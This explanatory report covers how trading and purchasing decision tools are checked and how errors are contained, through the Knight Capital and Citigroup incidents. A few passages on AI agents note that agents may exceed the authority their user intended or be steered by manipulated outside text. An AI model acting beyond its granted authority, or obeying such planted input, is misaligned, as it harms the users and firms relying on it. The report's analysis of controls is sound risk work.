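# AI decision tools in trading and logistics: how they fail, who oversees them and how errors are contained

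## How an automated decision becomes a trade or a shipment

An automated decision tool is software that chooses or proposes an operational action, such as a share order, a price or an inventory order. Fund managers use these tools to buy and sell large holdings, and retailers and warehouses use them to forecast demand, reorder goods and set prices. They have been common in share trading for years. In *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, Beason and Wahal (2020) counted 961 institutions that gave one brokerage firm $675 billion in orders between 2012 and 2016, all to be executed by four standard algorithms.

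Some newer tools are AI agents, large language models that can read data, operate other software and take actions in several steps. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's overview for the US brokerage regulator FINRA, lists "trade execution agents" among the kinds brokers have begun to explore.

Very little of this software trades shares or dispatches lorries directly. Its recommendations first pass through other systems, and firms put checks at several points along the way. The damage from a wrong number depends a good deal on which of those checks it goes through and on whether anyone can still undo the action afterwards.

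### From a fund's instruction to the exchange

A fund's share order begins with its portfolio manager, who decides what the fund holds. Beason and Wahal describe the usual route, in which the manager's instruction first goes into an order management system. This system tracks the fund's positions and cash, runs compliance checks, and may merge requests for the same share from several managers. The order then moves to an execution management system, where a trader sees live prices and picks a broker and an execution algorithm. The broker receives a parent order, meaning the full order the firm wants filled. Private investors' orders take a shorter route. According to an outline by staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, these orders go to a broker, which routes them to an exchange or another trading venue.

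The execution algorithm splits the parent order into smaller child orders, because buying everything at once would push up the price the fund pays. SEC staff (2014) made this point about institutional investors' large orders in a review of research on fast trading. *A Stochastic LQR Model for Child Order Placement in Algorithmic Trading* (2020) divides this work into two layers. The upper layer slices the parent order over time, for instance into five-minute buckets. The lower layer places each child order in the market, and a separate component, the smart order router, often picks the venue.

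The average parent order in Beason and Wahal's data was for $287,000 over 84 minutes. The 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, about 130 each, which is far too many for a person to approve one at a time. Each completed purchase or sale, called a fill, goes back to the fund's order management system and gets a timestamp at every step. The timestamps form part of the audit trail, a time-ordered record that others can use to reconstruct who decided what, and on what data.

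### Limits, blocks and the kill switch

A pre-trade limit is a check on size, price or exposure that runs before an order leaves the firm. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, recommends a maximum order size in the trader's own system, with further size checks at the broker and the exchange. It also recommends that systems reject any order in an instrument for which nobody has set a size limit. Without this rule, a system could treat a blank field as no limit.

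Trading controls test more than the size of an order. A price tolerance check rejects an order priced too far from the current market. A position limit applies to the trader's current holdings plus whatever its open orders would add. A data check blocks orders when incoming prices look stale. A repeated-execution limit switches a strategy off after a set number of automatic fills, and it stays off until an authorised person turns it back on.

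A limit can be a hard block, which the user cannot override, or a soft block, which is a warning the user can override. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a block is not hard if the trading desk can lift it, and that traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller pieces. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader have to take an active step to continue, such as entering the order details again.

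Many of these limits use notional value, the total market value of what an order would buy or sell. In a summary of UK regulators' expectations, the law firm Linklaters lists hard blocks on the notional value of each share in a basket and of the basket as a whole. The separate limit on the whole basket matters because the total can be far too large even when the amount for each share looks reasonable. Linklaters also lists blocks on price and on size relative to average daily trading volume.

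All of this is guidance on what firms should do. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined the actual arrangements at ten firms and judged the pre-trade controls adequate at all of them. Many firms ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that breached the controls could not leave the firm's gateway. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for the controls. The FCA relied on self-assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings, so its finding is better evidence that the controls exist than that they would work under stress.

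The kill switch backs up these limits by cancelling open orders and stopping new ones at once. FIA regards it as a last resort that may even be redundant where the trader, the broker and the exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. That condition is demanding, because every limit has to be set at the right level.

### People in the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene. A trader who approves a parent order is in the loop for that order and, at best, on the loop for the 130 or so child orders that follow. The trader may also override the tool by replacing its recommendation with their own decision. Approving an order gives the trader less control than overriding the tool. ESMA points out that an order still counts as algorithmic trading after a human has authorised it, because software determined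 its price, size or timing.

A hypothetical order shows how the controls act in sequence. Suppose a fund wants 6,000 shares at $50, a $300,000 order, but the trader types 60,000. The firm has a soft block at $1 million and a hard block at $5 million, so the $3 million order triggers only a warning. The trader checks the screen against the figure she just typed, sees that they match, and confirms. The algorithm starts buying 1,000 shares a minute. Each child order is worth only $50,000 and is priced close to the market, so it passes the price check too. After 12 minutes, a colleague watching the fills sees that the algorithm has bought 12,000 shares against an instruction for 6,000 and presses the kill switch. The fund sells the surplus 6,000 shares for 20 cents a share less than it paid and loses $1,200.

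Without the colleague, a position limit of 40,000 shares would have stopped the buying after 40 minutes. The firm would then have had 34,000 surplus shares and, at the same 20 cents a share, lost $6,800, probably more, since a bigger sale pushes the price down further. With two extra zeros instead of one, the order would have come to $30 million and the hard block would have rejected it immediately, so the larger typing error would have lost the firm less money. The firm can't simply lower its hard block to $1 million if it sometimes has genuine orders for $3 million. None of the limits include what the portfolio manager wanted. The colleague caught the error because she could see the instruction.

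### Fixed rules, statistical models and AI agents

The software that sets the quantities may be a fixed rule, a statistical model or an AI agent. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules, statistical models and large language models on identical parent orders, using April 2026 price data from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange.

Their simplest rule, time-weighted average price (TWAP), spreads an order evenly over time. To sell 6,000 shares between 10:30 and 11:00 in one order a minute, it sells 200 shares each time, whatever the market does. Rules like this are easy to test because the same input always gives the same output. But they also carry out a wrong input exactly as entered, and they keep to the schedule even when events have made it a bad one.

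A statistical model estimates what to do from past data. Shen and colleagues trained two: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and an LSTM, a neural network built for sequences. Many retail demand forecasts work on the same principle. These models become unreliable when conditions no longer resemble the training data. If a competitor opens across the road, for example, the model still returns a precise-looking number, with no sign that it has stopped fitting. Updating the model is also risky. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a materially different model that nobody has tested.

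Large language models have broad knowledge and need no task-specific training. Ruppert lists many ways agents can fail. They may exceed the authority their user meant to give them, lack knowledge of the trade, or take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. They can also hallucinate, or produce false statements that look like facts. An agent that reads outside text is exposed to manipulated input, meaning text or data that someone has altered to make the agent act against its user's interest. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, which is why Shen and colleagues ran every order eight times.

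Their design deals with some of this by never letting the language model write an order. The model returns scores, and a fixed formula converts the scores into quantities. In the 6,000-share example the half hour divides into six slots, and slot *n* receives this share of the order:

$$w_n = (1-\lambda c)\,\frac{1}{N} + \lambda c\,\frac{e^{a_n}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Here *N* is the number of slots, *a* is the model's preference for a slot, between −1 and 1, and *c* is its stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The researchers set λ, the weight on the model's output, at 0.3. A slot that would get 1,000 shares under TWAP therefore gets between about 750 and about 1,770, whatever the scores. A second formula keeps each minute's order within 50 percent of the TWAP quantity. Bad model output could still lead to bad trades within those limits, but it could not cause a sale of 60,000 shares.

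The better of the two language models beat TWAP by 1.02 basis points (hundredths of a percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 2.12. The best conventional method beat it by 0.37. Both results come from a simulation that made trading easier than it is in a real market. The simulated exchange filled any order that met the quoted price, regardless of size, so the fund's own orders never moved the market. In Beason and Wahal's real data, quotes moved by 0.84 basis points in the ten seconds after a passive child order (one that waits for a counterparty) and by 2.03 after an aggressive one (priced at the other side's quote). The simulation does not show whether effects of that size would erase the gain.

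Pre-trade limits apply to every kind of tool because they check the order, whatever reasoning produced it. FIA explicitly includes AI in its recommendations. But an order-size limit does not check an agent's changes to a forecast or a workbook cell.

### From a forecast to an invoice

An inventory purchase takes longer than a trade and involves more people. Software forecasts how much of an item a shop or factory will need. A reorder tool subtracts the stock on the shelf and the stock already on its way, adds a reserve, and proposes a quantity. A buyer approves the proposal, or the software approves it automatically if the cost is low. An approval limit requires someone more senior to sign for purchases above a set amount. Like a limit on the size of a trading order, it fails if a person or a tool can split one big purchase into several small ones.

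The approved proposal becomes a purchase order, the firm's formal request to the supplier. The supplier ships the goods, warehouse staff count what arrives and record a goods receipt, and the supplier then sends an invoice. Before paying, the accounts department runs a three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the goods receipt and the invoice. According to AccountingCoach, a bookkeeping education site, the details to compare include quantities, unit prices and terms, and the purpose is to avoid paying incorrect and perhaps fraudulent invoices.

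AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process* uses an order for ten toner cartridges as an example. If eight arrive and the supplier bills for ten, the documents don't match, so the company delays payment. The guide also recommends dividing the duties among different employees, so that stealing takes more than one dishonest person.

Business software can automate the comparison. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes a set-up that requires approval for any invoice with a discrepancy. In Microsoft's *Examples*, a fictional company sets a 10 percent tolerance on price totals. This avoids many trivial queries but would also let through a bill that is 9 percent too high.

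A more serious gap for automated ordering is that the match checks only whether the documents agree with one another, not whether the goods were needed. If a reorder tool orders 100 cartridges for an office that needs ten, and 100 arrive with a bill for 100, the documents match. The goods have usually arrived by the time of the check, so it protects the payment but does very little about the shipment. The approval step is therefore the only place to stop an order based on a bad forecast.

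### Spreadsheets between the systems

A person often transfers one system's output to the next, either in a spreadsheet or by reading it off one screen and typing it into another. Beason and Wahal mention that some firms link their order management and execution systems, which cuts errors and saves time, but evidently not all do. According to Linklaters, UK regulators want firms to rely less on spreadsheets for pricing trades, booking them and rebalancing portfolios, which suggests that firms still use them for this work. In purchasing, Amazon Business, which has services to sell, promotes automated invoice capture as a way to prevent the familiar errors of manual re-entry.

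Firms often use spreadsheets to move data between systems. They buy these systems from different vendors in different decades, and connecting two of them takes money and months of work, whereas nearly every system can export a table. A trading desk may also need a new calculation by Friday, and staff can build it in a spreadsheet without asking the IT department. People also like to look at the numbers before they send them on.

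Information can be lost when someone copies a decision by hand from one system to another. Funds and brokers exchange messages in a common format, the FIX protocol, which gives each field a fixed tag, so a quantity arrives labelled as a quantity. But a spreadsheet cell may hold only the number 1,240, and once someone copies that number elsewhere, it can lose its unit, the date of the data behind it and the name of whoever approved it. The receiving system can check whether the number is a plausible quantity but not whether it is the one someone approved, so a mistyped 2,140 passes just as easily. The audit trail also breaks here, because the new system's log begins with a user typing a number and doesn't record where the number came from.

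### Undoing a mistake

A fund that has bought too many shares can usually sell them within minutes and take the loss, though in a thinly traded share this takes longer and costs more. It can't count on the exchange to cancel the trade. FIA explains that exchange rulebooks typically allow the exchange to adjust or cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices within a time limit. FIA says it wants trades to stand wherever possible, and it prefers adjusting the price to cancelling the trade. The 60,000-share order above would probably not be adjusted or cancelled, because it traded at ordinary prices and only the quantity was wrong.

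A buyer can often cancel a purchase order cheaply in the first hour, before the supplier has packed anything. Once the lorry has left, someone must locate the goods, negotiate a return, pay for the transport, then inspect and reshelve whatever arrives, and fresh food may spoil on the way. But the buyer has more time than a trading desk to catch an error, because there are often days between the order and the delivery when a person can check the quantity and ring the supplier.

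## Knight Capital, 2012: an order router that did not stop

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its order router spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The router was conventional software that followed fixed rules.

Most of what outsiders know about the failure comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC detailed the controls the firm lacked but explained little about why its staff acted as they did. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the web operations engineer John Allspaw argued that nobody should read the order as a post-mortem, because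 the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with its rules and the people closest to the work had no voice in the order. His objection matters for any judgement about the staff, but much less for the technical sequence, which is fairly simple.

### Retired code and a reused flag

The router, SMARS, took parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. In July 2012 Knight was preparing new SMARS code for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for private investors' orders that would open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

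Knight's programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that travels with an order. If the server that received the order had the new code, "yes" meant that the order belonged to the new scheme, but if it had the old code, "yes" switched on Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier step in the router's sequence, to use it in another application. The move left Power Peg unable to stop when a parent order was complete, but Knight did not retest it. The fault did no harm for seven years because Knight no longer used Power Peg.

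From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few of the router's eight servers at a time, and a technician missed one. When the scheme opened, seven servers handled its orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg.

Suppose a customer wants 500 shares and Power Peg sends child orders for 100 shares each. A working counter would stop it after five fills, but without one it keeps sending identical child orders until someone disconnects the server. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't send that information to the router.

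### From 212 orders to four million trades

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders, which led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. That is about 18,900 executions per parent order, compared with an average of about 130 child orders per parent order in Beason and Wahal's brokerage data. The SEC referred to 4 million orders in its press release, but in its formal findings it gave that figure for executions and put the number of orders only in the "millions".

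Dividing the SEC's totals by 45 minutes gives these averages:

| | Total | Per minute | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,480 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

The actual pace was uneven. In the first minute of trading that morning, NYSE volume was 12 percent above its average for the previous seven days, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). By the third minute it was 116 percent above that average, and it peaked at 9:58 at about six times the usual level. Monitoring data quoted in *Nanex* (2012) show several stocks with more than 100 trades a second.

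The average execution was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have done little to prevent the damage, which came from repeated orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold shares it didn't own) about $3.15 billion in another 74.

The loss was roughly 7 percent of those positions combined. The SEC did not break it down, but its market figures suggest that Knight lost money by moving prices against itself. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. A firm that buys so heavily drives up the price it pays, and the price tends to fall back when it sells. Knight was also in a hurry to close its positions. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy shares from it at a discount. The SEC's account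 involves only customers' orders and retired code. It does not support an early theory in The Register (2012) that Knight had released a test program that bought at the higher quoted price and sold at the lower one.

According to the Daily Maverick, the NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices were at least 30 percent away from the opening price. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that one of them, Wizzard Software, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. All the other trades stood, so the exchange didn't rescue Knight either.

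Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* later put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. On 6 August Knight issued $400 million of convertible preferred shares (Knight Capital, 2012). By the following July it had combined with GETCO.

### The checks that could have stopped it

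A second technician could have caught the missed server before any trading began. Knight did not require a second review for the router and had no written procedure for installing code on it, though other groups at the firm had written procedures. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have prevented the event.

Allspaw doubts that reviews guarantee safety. He cites the engineer Nancy Leveson, who chaired a review of the Space Shuttle's software and found worrying gaps even though NASA spent $100 million a year maintaining the code. This is a good argument against relying on review alone, but it has less force here because checking whether eight servers hold the same files is far easier than finding a subtle bug in Shuttle software. The check takes minutes, and a script can do it.

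Knight deployed in stages, which normally exposes a fault while it affects only a few machines. But orders for the new scheme presumably did not arrive until it opened, so the early stages could not have tested the flag. A safer plan would have been to send a flagged test order through every server beforehand, then let only one server take live orders for the first few minutes of 1 August.

Knight had another chance to catch the error that morning. From about 8:01, the router received orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not review them. On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw asks whether such messages had appeared before, whether the recipients trusted them,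 and whether they contained enough information to act on. The SEC does not answer these questions. An e-mail to a group is a weak control if nobody in the group has the job of reading it. A firm could give one person that job on launch days, and postpone the launch if the router reports an error that nobody can explain.

Once trading began, Knight needed a check on the orders leaving the router, but it had no control that compared them with the orders entering it. Its customer interface, order management system and internal execution system all had controls against erroneous orders, but these came before the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine when they passed through those controls, and the error arose afterwards.

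Such a comparison needs little information. For a parent order of *Q* shares, let *F* be the number of shares already filled and *O* the number in child orders still waiting in the market. The check lets a new child order of *q* shares leave only if

$$q \le Q - F - O$$

In the 500-share example, *F* is 500 after five fills and *O* is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and the check blocks the sixth child order. The check must keep its own count of fills, because if it used the router's counter, it would fail whenever that counter did.

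Knight had a price limit that stopped the router from pricing an order more than 9.5 percent away from the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. The limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this kind. Even if it had applied, it would not have stopped orders in stocks whose prices moved by less than 9.5 percent.

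An automatic limit on exposure would have worked without anyone knowing about flags or counters. Fills that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order went into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million position limit. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace the account would have passed its limit within a second, and at a hundredth of that pace within a minute and a half. But Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders, and it had no automatic capital limit for the firm as a whole. Knight knew how to build such controls, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

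Knight relied on staff to watch its positions through a monitoring tool called PMON, and senior staff did notice large positions building up in the 33 Account at the market open. But PMON showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts and did not display the limits, which staff had to know already. In heavy trading it fell behind and its figures became inaccurate. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. The router would have made another 89,000 executions for each minute staff spent working this out.

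### Repairing the router while it traded

The NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, and a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts a call at about 9:35. Accounts differ on who ended the trading. Unnamed people in that report said the exchange called several times before deciding to shut Knight off, whereas the SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending orders. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that nobody at the firm could stop the program for more than half an hour, which astonished traders elsewhere who were used to having a kill switch.

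Knight's technology team spent this time looking for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was a reasonable guess, since the code was running for the first time. Allspaw points out that going back to the last working version is a normal way to repair a system.

The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but incoming orders still carried a flag set to "yes". Without the new code, that flag switched on Power Peg, so the seven servers began to behave like the eighth. The SEC did not say when the team removed the code, so there is no way to tell how much the removal added to the loss or whether it explains the peak at 9:58.

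Rolling back a system to an older version is safe only if that version can handle the inputs it will now receive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists automated rollback among the controls it draws from the Knight case, alongside checking every server, deleting dead code and sorting alerts properly. Automated rollback looks like the wrong remedy here. Unless Knight had already deleted Power Peg from the older version, an automatic rollback would have spread the fault to the seven servers even sooner.

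Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause of the fault. If Knight had done so at 9:35, five minutes into the 45-minute failure, it would have held perhaps a ninth of the eventual positions, and probably less because volume started slowly. It could then have looked for the fault with the router offline. The SEC therefore said that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff can follow such guidance without diagnosing the failure, so it isn't undermined by Allspaw's objection, which is true, that a document can't prescribe how to make a diagnosis.

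SMARS accounted for at least 1 percent of trading in listed US shares, and switching it off would have meant turning away or rerouting customers' orders on the first day of a new scheme. People who stop a system also get blamed for it. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the NYSE, which halted its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. He and three colleagues wrote to the *New York Times* praising the decision, but the newspaper instead ran a piece titled "The Bumbling and Irrelevant New York Stock Exchange". An employee who expects such criticism will take time to make certain before switching a system off. A written procedure can help by naming who may disconnect the system and setting the loss or position at which they must do it, so that nobody has to defend a personal judgement afterwards.

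### Narrow repairs after earlier errors

Knight had received an earlier warning about erroneous orders. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the data to generate live price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after an execution, and adding a test-data check to a checklist.

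These were sensible repairs to one system, but the SEC criticised Knight for limiting its responses to "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Knight did not broadly consider how to stop any other system that started sending bad orders, whatever the cause. The rule that made the quoting system stop after an execution provided this kind of protection, but only for that system.

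Knight's formal reviews had a similar gap. The first mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

Allspaw calls treating the 2011 loss as a warning a textbook case of hindsight bias, because warnings are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. A commenter on his Kitchen Soap post, JC, replied that the SEC's Market Access Rule had required controls at the point of market access since 2010. JC is right about the missing exposure limit, which Knight could have known it needed without an earlier accident. Allspaw's point is stronger for the 2011 loss alone, since stale test data would have led few people to check for a disabled counter in a different system.

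Deployment is still a weak point in the industry. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls but shortcomings in testing and deployment, Linklaters reported.

### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's router was deterministic (the same inputs always gave the same result), so engineers could reproduce the fault and test a repair. Brittle Stack's *One missed server and a $460 million trading loss* includes a simulator of the morning, built from the SEC's findings, that gives identical totals when run with the same random seed. Some of its settings are assumptions, so it demonstrates the mechanism better than the exact loss.

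An AI agent's answers can vary between runs, which makes retesting much less conclusive. A single test order in 2005 would probably have exposed Power Peg's missing brake. But suppose an agent ignores a completed order in one run out of 500. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^n$$

Each run has a 0.2 percent chance of revealing the fault, so it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Investigators also can't count on recreating the failure later, so they need a record made when it happened. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a simulator for testing the controls around trading agents, saves attempted orders, rejections, fills and alerts for replay.

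Comparing the files on every server is also less useful for an agent, which can misread its instructions even when all the files are identical. Checks on the orders themselves work better for agents, provided they run outside the AI model. But comparing the orders sent with the customer's request requires a number, such as the quantity each of Knight's customers had specified. A user who tells an agent to "keep my portfolio balanced" hasn't given one, so the check can't work until the user sets a budget or a maximum position.

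Newer software also has controls that nobody has connected. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) found that the broker Webull's interface for AI agents included limits on order value and quantity, but neither function that validates option orders called them. The $2 million limit on the 33 Account had much the same defect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) compares Power Peg with code that AI trading research projects describe in their papers but never run in their programs. It also classes Knight as a failure with no attacker. An agent that reads outside text may face an attacker, so testing only for accidental errors is not enough.

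Knight's experience with PMON also counts against relying on a person to watch an agent that trades quickly. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said it was probably unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank is considering whether kill switches are needed to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a crash, whereas Knight would have needed one on a single router.

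## Citigroup, 2022: a typing error, 711 warnings and an execution algorithm

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls stopped most of it, but over the next 14 minutes an execution algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, and the firm lost $48 million. Unlike Knight's router, the algorithm worked as designed, but the order it received was a mistake.

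Two British regulators investigated and fined Citigroup. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the morning of the error. The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it £33.9 million. Its *Final Notice* (2024) goes back to 2018 and draws on Citigroup's internal audits. The German regulator BaFin (2024) fined Citigroup's Frankfurt subsidiary another €12.975 million. Citigroup settled in Britain and did not dispute the FCA's findings. Both British notices describe the screens and limits in detail, but neither gives the trader's own explanation.

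Citigroup's German unit attributed the matter to "an individual error", according to Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*. That is a fair description of the typing error, but the equivalent desk in New York had a limit that would have rejected the whole order, so the same error would have cost nothing there.

### The wrong field and the missing price

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells derivatives that track a share or an index one for one. On the morning of a British bank holiday, a client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on MSCI World, an index of shares from many countries. Citigroup would take the other side, which would lose money if prices fell, so the trader set out to sell some of the underlying shares as a hedge, starting with $58 million in Europe.

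To do this, the trader needed a basket, a single instruction covering every share in the index in the right proportions. SOLA, an Excel add-in that could work out the proportions, was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader entered the trade directly into PTE, the desk's order management system, and selected a ready-made index of European shares outside the UK.

PTE accepted the size of a basket in either of two fields. One took its notional value in dollars and the other took a quantity, meaning a number of units of the index. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so a $58 million basket needed about 7,548 units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field, and the value in dollars became

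$$58{,}000{,}000 \times 7{,}684.40 = 445{,}695{,}200{,}000$$

Both regulators put the total at $444 billion and do not explain the small difference.

The trader did check the total before going on. PTE had a field called "value at benchmark", which multiplied the quantity by a reference price, in this case the index's closing price from the day before. The price came from an external data feed, and the feed was down. PTE substituted −1, so the field showed

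$$58{,}000{,}000 \times (-1) = -58{,}000{,}000$$

This was the figure the trader expected, and a minus sign may not have looked odd on a sale. The trader clicked "Execute".

Programmers often mark missing data with an impossible value, such as −1 for the price of an index. This is safe only if every calculation that reads the value checks for it first. PTE multiplied by it instead, and −1 was about the worst choice because multiplying by it leaves the size of the typed number unchanged. A default of zero would have shown a basket worth nothing, an equally wrong result but much easier to notice. The trader instead compared the typed number with itself and took the match as confirmation.

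According to the FCA, several other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one. PTE therefore had enough data to value the basket. Its order-by-order limits needed a value for each share, and a later screen added those values up. An obvious fix is to leave the benchmark field blank when the price is missing, or to use the last price the system received and show its date. Yesterday's index level might be a few percent out, but that is tiny compared with an error of a factor of more than 7,000.

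### What each control removed

The basket contained 349 orders, one for each share. PTE passed what remained of it to CitiSmart, Citigroup's system of execution algorithms, where the trader had chosen a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm. This type spreads an order over the day in proportion to the share's usual trading volume. The FCA gives the following figures, rounded, for each stage:

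| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | not given | $58 million |
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after execution began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
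| Sold on exchanges | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |
| Citigroup's loss | | $48 million |

Citigroup sold about 24 times what the trader had intended. The controls stopped 99.7 percent of the $444 billion, but that percentage makes them look more effective than they were, because the starting figure was absurdly high.

PTE's hard blocks stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was for about $1.3 billion, so most passed. PTE cancelled the 58 that broke a limit and let the other 291 continue. But all 349 orders came from the same typed number, so if one in six was impossibly large, the rest were wrong too. A rule that cancels the entire basket when any order hits a hard block would have ended the incident there. Traders would sometimes have to re-enter a good basket because of one bad order, but a basket with orders missing wouldn't give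 them the hedge they wanted anyway.

CitiSmart refused seven orders because their data was missing or their markets were closed for the holiday, not because of their size. Many of the later suspensions also came from controls designed for a different problem. CitiSmart suspends an order that generates messages too quickly, and the PRA counted 234 alerts for such suspensions. They were useful, but they came only after the selling had started.

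The VWAP schedule probably did more than any of these to limit the loss, because it sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion in 14 minutes. Even so, it sold about $1.7 million of shares a second. An algorithm built to finish quickly would have sold far more before anyone noticed, and the trader had not chosen VWAP to guard against typing errors.

MSCI's index for Europe outside the UK fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Nordot's *German financial regulator hits Citigroup with fine over trade error* describes a five-minute sell-off in Stockholm's main index. The regulators write only that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's orders, though they clearly treat the orders as a danger to the market. Citigroup's loss was about 3.4 percent of the value of the shares sold. Neither notice breaks the loss down, but Citigroup probably lost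 money as Knight had, because its own orders moved prices against it.

### 711 warnings and two clicks

At 08:56, PTE displayed 711 messages in a single box headed "Trade Limit Warning". The trader could see 18 of them without scrolling and would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read the rest. At two seconds a line, reading the whole list would have taken 24 minutes, longer than the incident lasted.

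According to the PRA, 65 of the messages in the box reported hard blocks and the other 646 reported soft ones. Most of the soft warnings repeated, for one share after another, that the order exceeded $50 million or 30 percent of the share's average daily trading volume. The only message about the basket as a whole was at the bottom of the list. The desk had a $100 million soft limit on a basket's total value, and this basket was more than 4,000 times that size. But the check depended on the missing index price, so the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Wave notional was Citigroup's term for the value of the whole basket.

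PTE handled the missing price more transparently here than in the benchmark field, because it showed that it had no figure, but it still let the trader continue. A check that can't run should count as a failed check, at least for an order that triggers hundreds of other warnings. FIA's advice to reject orders in any instrument without a size limit follows the same logic. The drawback is that a broken feed would stop the desk from trading until the feed returned or someone with authority supplied a price, which would be expensive on some mornings.

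The box had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first without scrolling down, and PTE dropped all 646 soft warnings at once.

A short second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed the number of orders (291) and their total value (about $196 billion), and the trader clicked "OK".

Alert overload, in which people receive so many warnings that they stop examining them, is a natural explanation for the first click. The best evidence that it affected this desk comes from an incident 18 months earlier. In November 2020 a Delta One trader was hedging a $12.5 million basket when the same kind of pop-up warned that some orders carried a client's price limit. The trader closed it and sent the orders. The warning was correct, because a software release had wrongly applied price limits to Citigroup's own trades. The trader noticed the problem only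 because the orders were taking so long to fill, and the firm lost a small amount. The PRA records that the trader indicated to the firm that traders frequently got this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits.

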